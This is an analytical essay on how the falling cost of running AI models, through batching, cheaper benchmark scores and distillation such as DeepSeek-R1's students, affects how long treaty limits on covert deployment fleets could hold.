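# How the falling cost of running AI models affects treaty limits on their deployment

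## What it takes to run a model, and why a treaty might rely on it

Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit what states may do with powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of the limits apply to training, the computation that creates a model, and others apply to deployment, the use of an existing model. Limits on deployment matter most when a dangerous model already exists, because a ban on further training does not stop a state from using a copy it has stolen or secretly kept.

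Running a model widely takes many specialised chips, so a state that cheated on a deployment limit would have to hide those chips (a covert fleet) as well as the model. But the cost of reaching any given level of AI performance falls several-fold a year, which lets the fleet shrink and still do the same work. How long a deployment limit can last depends largely on how fast the fleet can shrink and how small a fleet inspectors can still find.

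### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and large models have tens or hundreds of billions of them. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. For each token, the chip multiplies each active parameter by an intermediate value and adds the result to a running total, which gives the usual rule of thumb that inference takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. Every parameter is active for every token in a dense model, while a mixture of experts is a sparse design that uses only a small part of the model for each token.

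*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) describes two phases in running a model. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the rest one at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but decode leaves them mostly idle because the chip has to fetch the active weights from memory for every new token and uses them only briefly. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from the chip's memory to its arithmetic units, therefore often sets the speed.

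The weights of a dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, take up 140 GB. Nvidia lists its H100 data-center chip as having 80 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so the model needs two chips, with a combined bandwidth of 6.7 TB/s. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, which takes about 21 milliseconds at that rate. A single user can therefore get at most about 48 tokens per second, however fast the chips can calculate.

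Two H100s can calculate far faster than they can generate text for a single user. Each token takes 140 billion operations, and the pair can perform roughly 2,000 trillion a second at 16 bits, so one user occupies about a third of one percent of their arithmetic capacity. In principle, the pair could read a 4,096-token prompt in 0.3 seconds, but writing an answer of the same length would take 85 seconds.

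### Why many users are cheaper than one

Since the weights have to come out of memory anyway, the chip can apply them to many users' tokens on each pass. Engineers call this batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, for short prompts and a dense model on one chip:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

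N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of users in the batch and C the chip's arithmetic speed. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, which is the same for any number of users. The right-hand term is the time to do the arithmetic, which grows with each user. Until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, adding a user adds almost no time. For an H100 at 16 bits, the two terms are equal at about 300 users. By this estimate, the pair of chips that gave one person 48 tokens per second could give 300 people 48 each, or about 14,000 tokens per second in total.

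Memory becomes the limit well before that. To avoid recomputing everything at each step, the chip stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the text it has already read. Each user needs a separate store, known as a KV cache. *Framing LLM Inference*, an online technical guide, calculates that a 70-billion-parameter Llama-type model needs 1.34 GB of cache for a single 4,096-token prompt. Two H100s have 20 GB to spare once the weights are loaded, enough for 14 such users rather than 300. The caches also take time to read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth limits this part of the work at any batch size, because users share the weights but not the caches.

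Even so, 14 users on two chips get about 42 tokens per second each, close to 600 in total. That is twelve times the lone user's output, for a small loss of speed per user. Spreading the AI model over more chips helps further, since the weights then fill a smaller share of the memory. Erdil's full model allows for long prompts, for delays when chips exchange results, and for chips that sustain only about 75% of their nominal bandwidth. In that model, an efficient arrangement for Llama 3 70B, an openly published model from Meta, at 16 bits is eight H100s serving 127 users at 69 tokens per second each. That is about 1,100 tokens per second per chip, compared with 24 for the lone user.

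Users with overlapping prompts gain even more, because the serving program can store the common part once. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that a small model on a 24 GB chip could handle at most 15 simultaneous requests of 4,096 tokens if the prompts share nothing, and at most 139 if 90% of every prompt is the same. A fleet of agents (running copies of a model that work through tasks in many steps and use tools) tends to have heavily overlapping prompts, since every copy starts from the same instructions and tool descriptions.

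### From tokens to a fleet

For the purposes of a treaty, the useful output of all this is a number of chips:

chips = concurrent agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ throughput per chip

Throughput is the number of tokens a chip produces per second when each agent runs at a stated speed. The definition must include the speed because a provider can usually raise one by lowering the other. The table applies the formula to 10,000 agents working at once.

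| Arrangement (16-bit weights, H100s) | Users per group of chips | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, each chip | Chips for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 2 chips, no batching | 1 | 48 | 24 | 20,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 2 chips, memory full | 14 | 42 | 300 | 1,430 |
| Llama 3 70B, 8 chips (Erdil) | 127 | 69 | 1,100 | 630 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 31 chips (Erdil) | 80 | 35 | 90 | 3,900 |

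The first two rows are theoretical ceilings and the last two come from a model of the hardware, so none of them is a measurement, and working systems fall short of them. *Inference Arithmetic*, a worked calculation for a model of similar size at lower precision, reports that real installations reach 20 to 50% of their theoretical peak throughput. But agents also spend part of their time waiting for tools, and they require no arithmetic while they wait. The number to use in the formula is therefore the number of agents producing tokens at a given moment, which may be well below the number "employed".

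The chip counts in the last column vary widely, even allowing for large errors in the estimates. Better serving cuts the number of chips needed for the same model from 20,000 to 630. The largest model in the table, with about six times the parameters, needs six times as many chips as the best 70-billion arrangement, and its agents run at half the speed. Any estimate of how many chips a covert fleet needs therefore applies only to a particular model, served in a particular way, at a particular speed.

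The number of chips needed to run a model is also distinct from the price of running it. Erdil's estimate for the eight-chip arrangement is $0.52 per million tokens, assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour. If rents halved, the price would also halve, but the fleet would still need 630 chips. The amount of physical computation is a third quantity. Newer chips each do more computation, so a state that acquires them can do the same amount with fewer chips to hide.

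To add up chips of different kinds, analysts use the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For older chips that cannot work at 8 bits, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit speed instead. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

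Epoch calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. One weakness for inference is that it counts arithmetic, while decode speed often depends on memory bandwidth. According to NVIDIA's product page, the H100 NVL, a variant of the standard H100, has about 84% of the standard chip's 8-bit speed but 16% more memory bandwidth. It therefore counts as 0.84 of an H100-equivalent. An inspector who counted H100-equivalents would rate a hidden room of NVLs below a room with the same number of standard H100s, even though the NVLs would be faster for much inference work.

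Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The 630 chips in the table amount to about 0.03% of that.

### Why chips might constrain what weights cannot

The 140 GB of weights in the example fit on an ordinary portable drive. Once a copy has left the building, inspectors can't be confident of getting it back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that strong security around the weights may be the only chance to monitor inference, because a monitor would otherwise have to know of every running copy. It adds that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

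Chips are easier to regulate because they are physical, draw power (up to 700 watts for an H100) and come from few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips, and they recommend tracking chips from the factory onward rather than searching for secret data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a model in high demand needs thousands, in specialized data centers. So a state that has secretly kept a forbidden model can run it, but may be unable to run enough copies to make it economically or militarily important.

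Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still pays the full cost of running it, and that the running cost dominates if developers come to depend on heavy computation for each task. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If each task took 100 times as much computation, the same chips could run only 1% as many copies.

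Reductions in the computation each task needs are a problem for a treaty. If a task comes to need a hundredth of the computation, a covert fleet can run 100 times as many copies of a model on the same chips, or the same number of copies on 1% of them.

An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), notes that training works best with all the chips in one place, whereas operators can spread inference over many sites quite easily. The fleet in the third row of the table consists of 79 groups of eight chips, and no group has to be near any other. Counting chips as they leave the factory therefore works much better for dispersed inference than looking for large buildings.

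### Limits in words and limits in fact

A treaty can explicitly restrict deployment through legal limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists rules that states might adopt. One would have states refrain from deploying a model at large scale while it poses unmanageable security risks. Another would require safeguards, such as filters on inputs and checks on outputs, wherever a frontier model runs at scale. Inspectors could enforce these legal limits fairly well in data centers that a state has declared, where they can examine what the chips are doing.

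A deployment constraint can also be practical, meaning that the state lacks the chips to deploy more, whatever the treaty permits. In a hidden facility, only the practical limit has any effect, because nobody is there to check the filters. A rule against undeclared data centers, backed by tracking of new chips, is a legal measure meant to keep the practical limit in place. An agreement could also limit deployment without mentioning it, by capping the number of chips outside inspection.

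Both kinds have a lower limit. Baker and colleagues define large-scale deployment as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They concede that smaller uses of frontier models may also be dangerous, and that their methods do not necessarily cover them. By that definition, 10,000 agents on Llama 3 70B would be a small-scale deployment. The model is modest by current standards, so this example is not alarming by itself, but it shows that a useful workforce can fall far below the threshold once a model is cheap enough to run. Hidden capacity also becomes harder to detect as it gets smaller, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes this problem as eventually intractable.

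Scarcity of chips does not prevent some harmful uses of AI. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimated how much computation several kinds of malicious campaign need, including deepfake images, voice-clone scams and social media posts by networks of fake accounts. Ten V100s, an old Nvidia chip, would exceed the upper estimate for each campaign, and all ten would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Ord makes a similar exception for tasks where a few good answers are enough, such as learning how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. The case for deployment constraints is strongest where harm or advantage grows with the number of copies running, as in sustained cyber operations against many targets or a large automated research effort.

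### Fixed weights and fixed capability

How quickly the practical limit erodes depends on what one holds constant.

Suppose first that a state has one particular set of weights and can get no other. It can still improve the serving software, store the weights in fewer bits, and obtain better chips. At 8 bits instead of 16, the example model shrinks to 70 GB and its weights take half as long to read on each pass. The memory left over on two H100s rises from 20 GB to 90 GB, enough for 67 users with 4,096-token prompts instead of 14. The increase in users is this large only because memory was so tight at 16 bits. But none of these improvements changes the number of active parameters, so each token still takes 2 FLOP per active parameter. At 16 bits, an H100 cannot exceed about 7,000 tokens per second on this model even with perfect software. Erdil's efficient arrangement already reaches 1,100,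 so better software on the same chips and in the same format could cut the fleet by a factor of six or seven at most, and in practice by less.

If we instead fix what the model can do, for instance as a set score on a named benchmark, the state can use any model that achieves it. All the same improvements remain available, and the state can also switch to a model that needs less computation. If an 8-billion-parameter model came to match the 70-billion one at the tasks that matter, the arithmetic per token would fall almost ninefold. Its 16-bit weights would take up 16 GB and fit on a single small data-center chip. Another replacement could follow a year later. The ceiling that applies to fixed weights is therefore absent here. The measured declines in the price of a given test score are of this kind, and they are much faster than chips alone could deliver.

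*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, draws a related distinction for training. As methods and hardware improve, more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect). The same improvements raise the performance available to everyone, including those with the most computing power (the performance effect). For inference, the access effect shrinks the covert fleet needed to run a model of a given capability. Because of the performance effect, states with large legal fleets may meanwhile have moved on to more capable models. An agreement that only aims to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead might therefore tolerate some erosion of its limits, but one that aims to keep a specific dangerous capability out of use could not.

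Which of the two cases applies depends partly on the treaty. A state that holds stolen weights and can neither train nor obtain a successor gets only the slower gains. If other countries keep publishing open models, or if the state's own researchers can train a small model to imitate the large one, the state gets the faster gains as well. A limit on deployment therefore depends on what the agreement says about training and research, even if its drafters did not intend to restrict either.

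## The price of a fixed test score, 2021 to 2026

Most of the evidence on how fast AI is getting cheaper comes from market prices. Researchers choose a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), fix a score on it, and find the cheapest model on sale at each date that reaches that score. The cost of answering a question is the number of tokens the model reads and writes, multiplied by what the provider charges for each. The fixed-performance cost at a given date is the lowest cost per question among the models that reach the score.

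Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, applied this method to five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter. At that pace, the cost falls about 13× in a year, to about 8% of its starting level. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report, put the yearly fall at 7–10× for game-based puzzles and 16–19× for mathematics. They also cite coarser evidence suggesting that the trend goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

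In one example, Roodman and Bye estimate that a model OpenAI released on January 31, 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for an average of $0.30 per question. They call the model o3, but OpenAI released o3-mini that day, a smaller and cheaper model, and released o3 itself in April. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in a family of three, and it scored as well for $0.0004 per question. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, which works out to about 80-fold a year.

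The cost of achieving a given test score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% per quarter, or a factor of 75 per year. Two years later, it falls by 32% per quarter, or a factor of 4.7 per year. If the pace slowed steadily, the total fall over the two years would be about 350-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

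A treaty would probably restrict capabilities that had appeared only recently, and the prices of those fall fastest. But if part of the drop comes from a shrinking premium on new capabilities, the computation behind each answer has fallen by less than the price.

### Earlier estimates

Earlier studies compared the per-token prices of models that reach a given score. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the investment firm a16z, used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only publicly accessible model that could score 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model that could do so was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06. The price had fallen 1,000×, or 10× a year. For a score of 83%, prices fell about 62× between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2024, or about 12× a year.

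Smaller models account for much of the 1,000-fold fall in price. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion, so at 2 FLOP per parameter the arithmetic per token fell nearly 60-fold, or almost 4× a year. That reduction does not depend on what anyone charged. The remaining factor of about 17 has to come from the other causes Appenzeller lists, which include better chips, lower precision, better software and thinner profit margins. Appenzeller also warns that developers can train models on MMLU's questions, deliberately or by accident. A small model might then match GPT-3 on the test without matching it elsewhere.

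*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025), from Epoch AI, extended the comparison to six benchmarks and found that prices fell by between 9× and 900× a year. It highlights the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, which fell by 40× a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.50 a year later, and Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, cost $0.12 in December 2024. That is a fall of about 310× in 21 months, or 27× a year. The 40× figure comes from a trend line fitted through all the points, so the same data can give different rates depending on the method. GPT-4 also scored only 33% on the test, where guessing gets about 25%.

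The fastest price declines come from short series. One of the steepest tracks the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to the price of Phi 4 seven months later. It contains four models, and most of the fall comes with the last. The fitted trend is a fall of close to 900× a year, extrapolated from seven months of data. Cottier and colleagues note that the fastest falls were the most recent and that it is less clear they will persist. The slow end of their range comes from a longer series, in which the price of matching an early GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, fell about 9× a year over 18 months.

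### Algorithms, hardware and competition

None of these estimates shows how much of the fall is physical. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models, always using the cheapest provider. To get the price of completing a whole test, they multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They also used a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems for which they had only 21 prices.

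For each benchmark they estimated the equation

log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)). It gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, where each extra point is usually harder to win. A rise from 85% to 95% counts about three times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price when the score stays the same. For example, a value of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

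The main estimates leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. The table shows the yearly fall in price, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value models, open-weight only | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.8× (2.1–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 7.0× (3.7–13.2) |
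| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | 1.6× (0.4–6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a fall of 5–10× a year. The software result is the weakest because its interval includes 1×, which would mean no fall. This weakness matters when assessing a covert fleet, because fixing software is closer to what a fleet of agents would do than answering exam questions is.

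They also sorted models into bands by GPQA score and fitted a trend to the prices of the cheapest models in each band. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top band and 1.7 a year in the lowest. This agrees with Roodman's finding that prices fall fastest for newly reached levels of performance, although the bands here differ in difficulty as well as in age.

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to separate the causes. Any company with chips can sell access to these models, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, the fall for all best-value models is 1.15 times the fall for open-weight ones, and they attribute this kind of gap to competition. They then divide the open-weight figure of 4.6× by the yearly improvement in hardware per dollar. This leaves 3.2×, which they call algorithmic progress,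 a broad category that includes better training data, distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one) and mixture-of-experts designs.

The hardware step is slightly inconsistent with its source. The source reports that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but the paper's tables treat costs as falling by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 would raise the algorithmic part from 3.2× to 3.5×, a minor change given the other uncertainties.

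The part they attribute to competition varies much more between tests than the algorithmic part. The same calculation gives 1.15× for competition on GPQA Diamond and 2.5× on mock AIME, while the algorithmic part is 3.2× on one and 3.3× on the other. Either margins shrank far more on models good at mathematics, or the gap between open and closed models also reflects technical differences. If the closed developers made technical gains of their own, some of the price decline attributed to competition is physical.

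*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself, which requires an estimate of how fast inference efficiency improves. The paper uses the GPQA figure of 3.22× per year as its main estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. Over three years, the low end compounds to a factor of 3.7 and the high end to about 300.

Tadepalli also gives reasons to doubt the estimate beyond its statistical interval. It comes from a small set of open models over a short period, with computation inferred from prices instead of measured. Tadepalli therefore gives it half the weight in an average and divides the rest among three estimates of progress in training language models and image classifiers. Those three cover about a decade and are based on direct counts of operations, but they concern training, while a covert fleet depends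 on inference. The average is about 2.5× a year.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Period | Price measured | Models included | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021–2024 | Per token, at a fixed score | Cheapest | 10× |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2021–2025 | Per token, at a fixed score | Cheapest | 9–900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Per completed test, at a fixed score | Best-value | 5–10× |
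| Roodman | 2023–2026 | Per question, at a fixed score | Cheapest | 13× |
| Zhu | 2025–2026 | Per token, adjusted for quality | Whole market | 2.1× |
| Du | 2020–2026 | Per token, within a price tier | Selected releases | 1.6–1.9× |

One cause of disagreement is whether price is measured per token or per question. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so a model can be cheaper per token but more expensive per question. At $10 per million tokens, a question that uses 1,000 tokens costs one cent, while at $2 per million tokens, a question that uses 10,000 tokens costs two cents. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimates are lower than those of Cottier and colleagues. Their other reasons are that they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark and that their data start in 2024, after the early years of the market.

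For the years before 2025, the choice between measuring price per token and cost per test may matter less than supposed. In a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words, Cottier and colleagues report that they checked six of their trends using the number of tokens each test consumed, and found that the cost of completing the tests had fallen about as fast as the price per token.

Which models are counted matters more. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, including every model rather than only the best-value ones cuts the GPQA figure from 5.3× to 3.8×. For open-weight models alone, the figure drops from 4.6× to 1.2×, with an interval that includes no fall in price. The typical open model was therefore little cheaper at a given score than its predecessors. A state choosing a model for a covert fleet would look for the most efficient one available, so the rate for best-value models is more relevant.

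Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the whole market, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu estimated each model's quality from its benchmark scores and found that prices at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of about 2.1. When Zhu compared each model only with itself, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. Providers seldom cut an existing model's price by much, so buyers get most of the savings by switching to a newer one. This fits the distinction between fixed weights and fixed capability, although a provider's costs can fall without any change in its posted price.

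Zhu also tested the effect of leaving out benchmarks that show signs of contamination, meaning that their questions have leaked into training data. This barely changed the ranking of models but moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. Researchers who choose different benchmarks could therefore agree on which models are better but disagree substantially about how fast the price of a given quality is falling.

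*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by price instead of by score. Among economy models, which cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, the price halved every 1.10 years, and in the middle tier every 1.55 years. Flagship models, at more than $5, showed almost no consistent trend. These rates are low because the method misses much of what buyers gain when models within a tier improve, or when a model's price falls far enough to move it into the tier below. Du's results therefore describe what companies charge for their cheap and expensive products, not how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls.

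### From the market rate to a covert fleet's rate

A state that owns its chips gains nothing when providers accept lower profit margins, because its fleet still needs as many chips as before. The relevant rate for a covert fleet is therefore the physical one, which is 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond rather than 5.3×. That rate assumes the state keeps replacing its chips with newer ones. If inspectors can cut off the supply of new chips, only the algorithmic part remains, at about 3× a year.

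Luna shows how far a model's price can move independently of the hardware. On July 30, 2026, three weeks after launching the model, OpenAI cut its price by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Roodman and Bye's GPQA figure of $0.0004 per question probably uses this reduced price, at which that amount buys at most 333 output tokens. At the launch price it would have bought at most 67, very little for a PhD-level problem, even ignoring the cost of the input. If so, this one price cut accounts for a factor of 5 in the 725-fold fall, and without it the rate would be about 28× a year instead of 80×.

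OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the cut as passing on gains in efficiency. According to a companion article, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chips reduced serving costs by 20%. Improvements to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in parallel, made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these gains come to about 1.4×, well short of 5×. OpenAI also reports large savings from distributing work more evenly across its chips but gives no figure, so the total efficiency gain may be greater than 1.4×. Competition probably contributed too. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported growing pressure on the company from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. A state running a stolen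 copy of Luna could have benefited from the technical improvements if it could reproduce them, but not from any reduction in OpenAI's margin.

Reasoning models are a similar case. Du notes that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its o1 model, while the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 for a rival, R1, released in early 2025. Du concludes that the premium on reasoning models reflected market power, since DeepSeek could not have charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. The argument is suggestive, but R1 may need less computation per token than o1.

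Shrinking margins may explain only part of the difference between Roodman's 13× and the open-weight rate of 4.6×. Roodman's data also cover 2026 and other benchmarks, and technical progress may have sped up. Nobody has yet split the 13× into its causes, so the physical rate since late 2025 could be well above 3×. A treaty that relied on the older figure might therefore overestimate how long a covert fleet would stay large.

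The hardware gain of 1.3× a year measures work per dollar, but inspectors look for chips. If a new chip does three times the work of an old one and costs twice as much, work per dollar rises by only 1.5×, while the number of chips a state must hide to do the same work falls by two-thirds. The 1.3× figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast a fleet can shrink when the state can obtain the latest chips.

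Arithmetic speed can also be a poor measure of what chips contribute. According to Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and the connections between chips. If similar improvements took place in 2024 and 2025, some of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms came from chips. A state confined to old chips would then see its fleet shrink by less than 3× a year.

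### Subsidies and real work

Subsidies from investors make the decline in these prices look faster than it is only if they cover a growing share of the cost. Such subsidies are a common objection to all these figures. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested that the curve would look much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. If a provider sells below cost, the price understates the computation involved. But a subsidy that covers a constant share of the cost lowers every price in the series by the same proportion, so the rate of decline stays the same.

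The effect of a growing subsidy is also limited. If providers went from charging twice their costs to charging half of them over three years, prices would fall 4× more than costs, or about 1.6× more per year. A measured price decline of 13× a year would then reflect a cost decline of about 8×. Subsidies are less likely to distort the open-weight figures, since companies hosting someone else's model have little reason to sell at a loss for long. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a listed price of zero, which they took to be promotional offers.

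The second objection is that a test score is a poor measure of useful work. Another reader, Mira, argued that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking and human approval, and would fall much more slowly than the price of answering test questions. OpenAI similarly tells its business customers that the full cost of a task includes employees' time, review and rework, and that a more expensive model can be cheaper overall if it succeeds at the first attempt. A covert fleet needs more chips for retries and for the extra tokens that an agent uses on a long task. Human review may slow the state down or cost it money, but it does not require chips.

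Zhu's results give this objection some support. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices dropped. This need not contradict Roodman, who tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Buyers who keep switching to newer models that generate longer reasoning can end up paying as much as before, or even more, while those satisfied with an old level of performance pay far less. Likewise, a covert fleet shrinks only if the state is content to keep doing the same work.

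The cost of a fixed score has also fallen steeply on some tests that resemble real tasks. BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure facts, which takes many steps and the use of tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% at a total cost of $33.27, and that three months later Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33 at its launch price. That is a 25-fold fall, but OpenAI was comparing two of its own products on a test it chose. OpenAI also says that Luna performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, about a 17-fold fall.

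More seriously, two models with the same score may not be interchangeable. A small model can match a large one on exam questions and still fail more often on long or unfamiliar tasks. A state that needed the large model's reliability would then have to keep running it, or run the small one many times and check the results. Its fleet would therefore shrink more slowly than the benchmarks imply, by an amount that depends on the task. The evidence is thinnest for the sustained, many-step work that treaty negotiators would most want to limit. The closest benchmark to such work in Gundlach and colleagues' data is SWE-bench, and the estimate for it is compatible with anything from a price rise of almost 50% a year to a fall of 32× a year.

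## Small models trained on large ones: DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions

A small model (the student) can reach a large model's test score through distillation, which means learning from the large model (the teacher). A state could secretly distill a stolen model. How much this would shrink a covert fleet depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student keeps.

### How a student learns

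Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to copy the probabilities that a larger network gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. An image classifier shown a photo of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still far higher than the one it gives "carrot". These ratios carry information about how the large network generalises. For a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next.

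A network first computes a raw score z for each answer, then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, which lets the student learn from the small ones. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 5. Training then minimises

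loss = −w × T² × Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − w) × log q_c

In the first term, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, both computed at the same high temperature. In the second, q_c is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with much less weight on the second. The factor T² keeps the first term's effect on training from shrinking as the temperature rises.

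On a test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the probabilities the large one gave each digit, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted a single parameter that made the answer "3" too unlikely, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

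A state that holds the teacher's weights can compute these probabilities, but customers of a commercial model usually see only its text. They can use a simpler method, collecting the teacher's written answers and fine-tuning the student to predict them token by token. The loss is then only the second term, with the teacher's next token in place of the correct answer.

### DeepSeek-R1's six students

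DeepSeek used the simpler method in January 2025, when it released six small models alongside R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company collected about 600,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, sampling several answers to each problem and keeping only the correct ones. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions. It then fine-tuned existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families for two or three passes over the whole set.

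DeepSeek also trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a reward. DeepSeek rewarded answers mainly for being correct. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
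|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
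| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers outscored the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test, including by more than 25 points on AIME.

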